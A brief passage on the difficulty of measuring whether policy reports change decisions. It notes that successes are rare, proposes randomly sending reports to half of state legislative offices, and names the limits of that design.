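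The main difficulty is that successes may be rare. If one report in 20 changes a decision, a list of 40 reports has about a 13% chance of containing no successes, and a typical list would contain only two. In state legislatures, authors could learn more from the same effort by sending a new report to a random half of the offices and comparing the bills that each half introduced. That method can't work with a single president, and a two-year study would miss a book that changes an official's mind ten years later.
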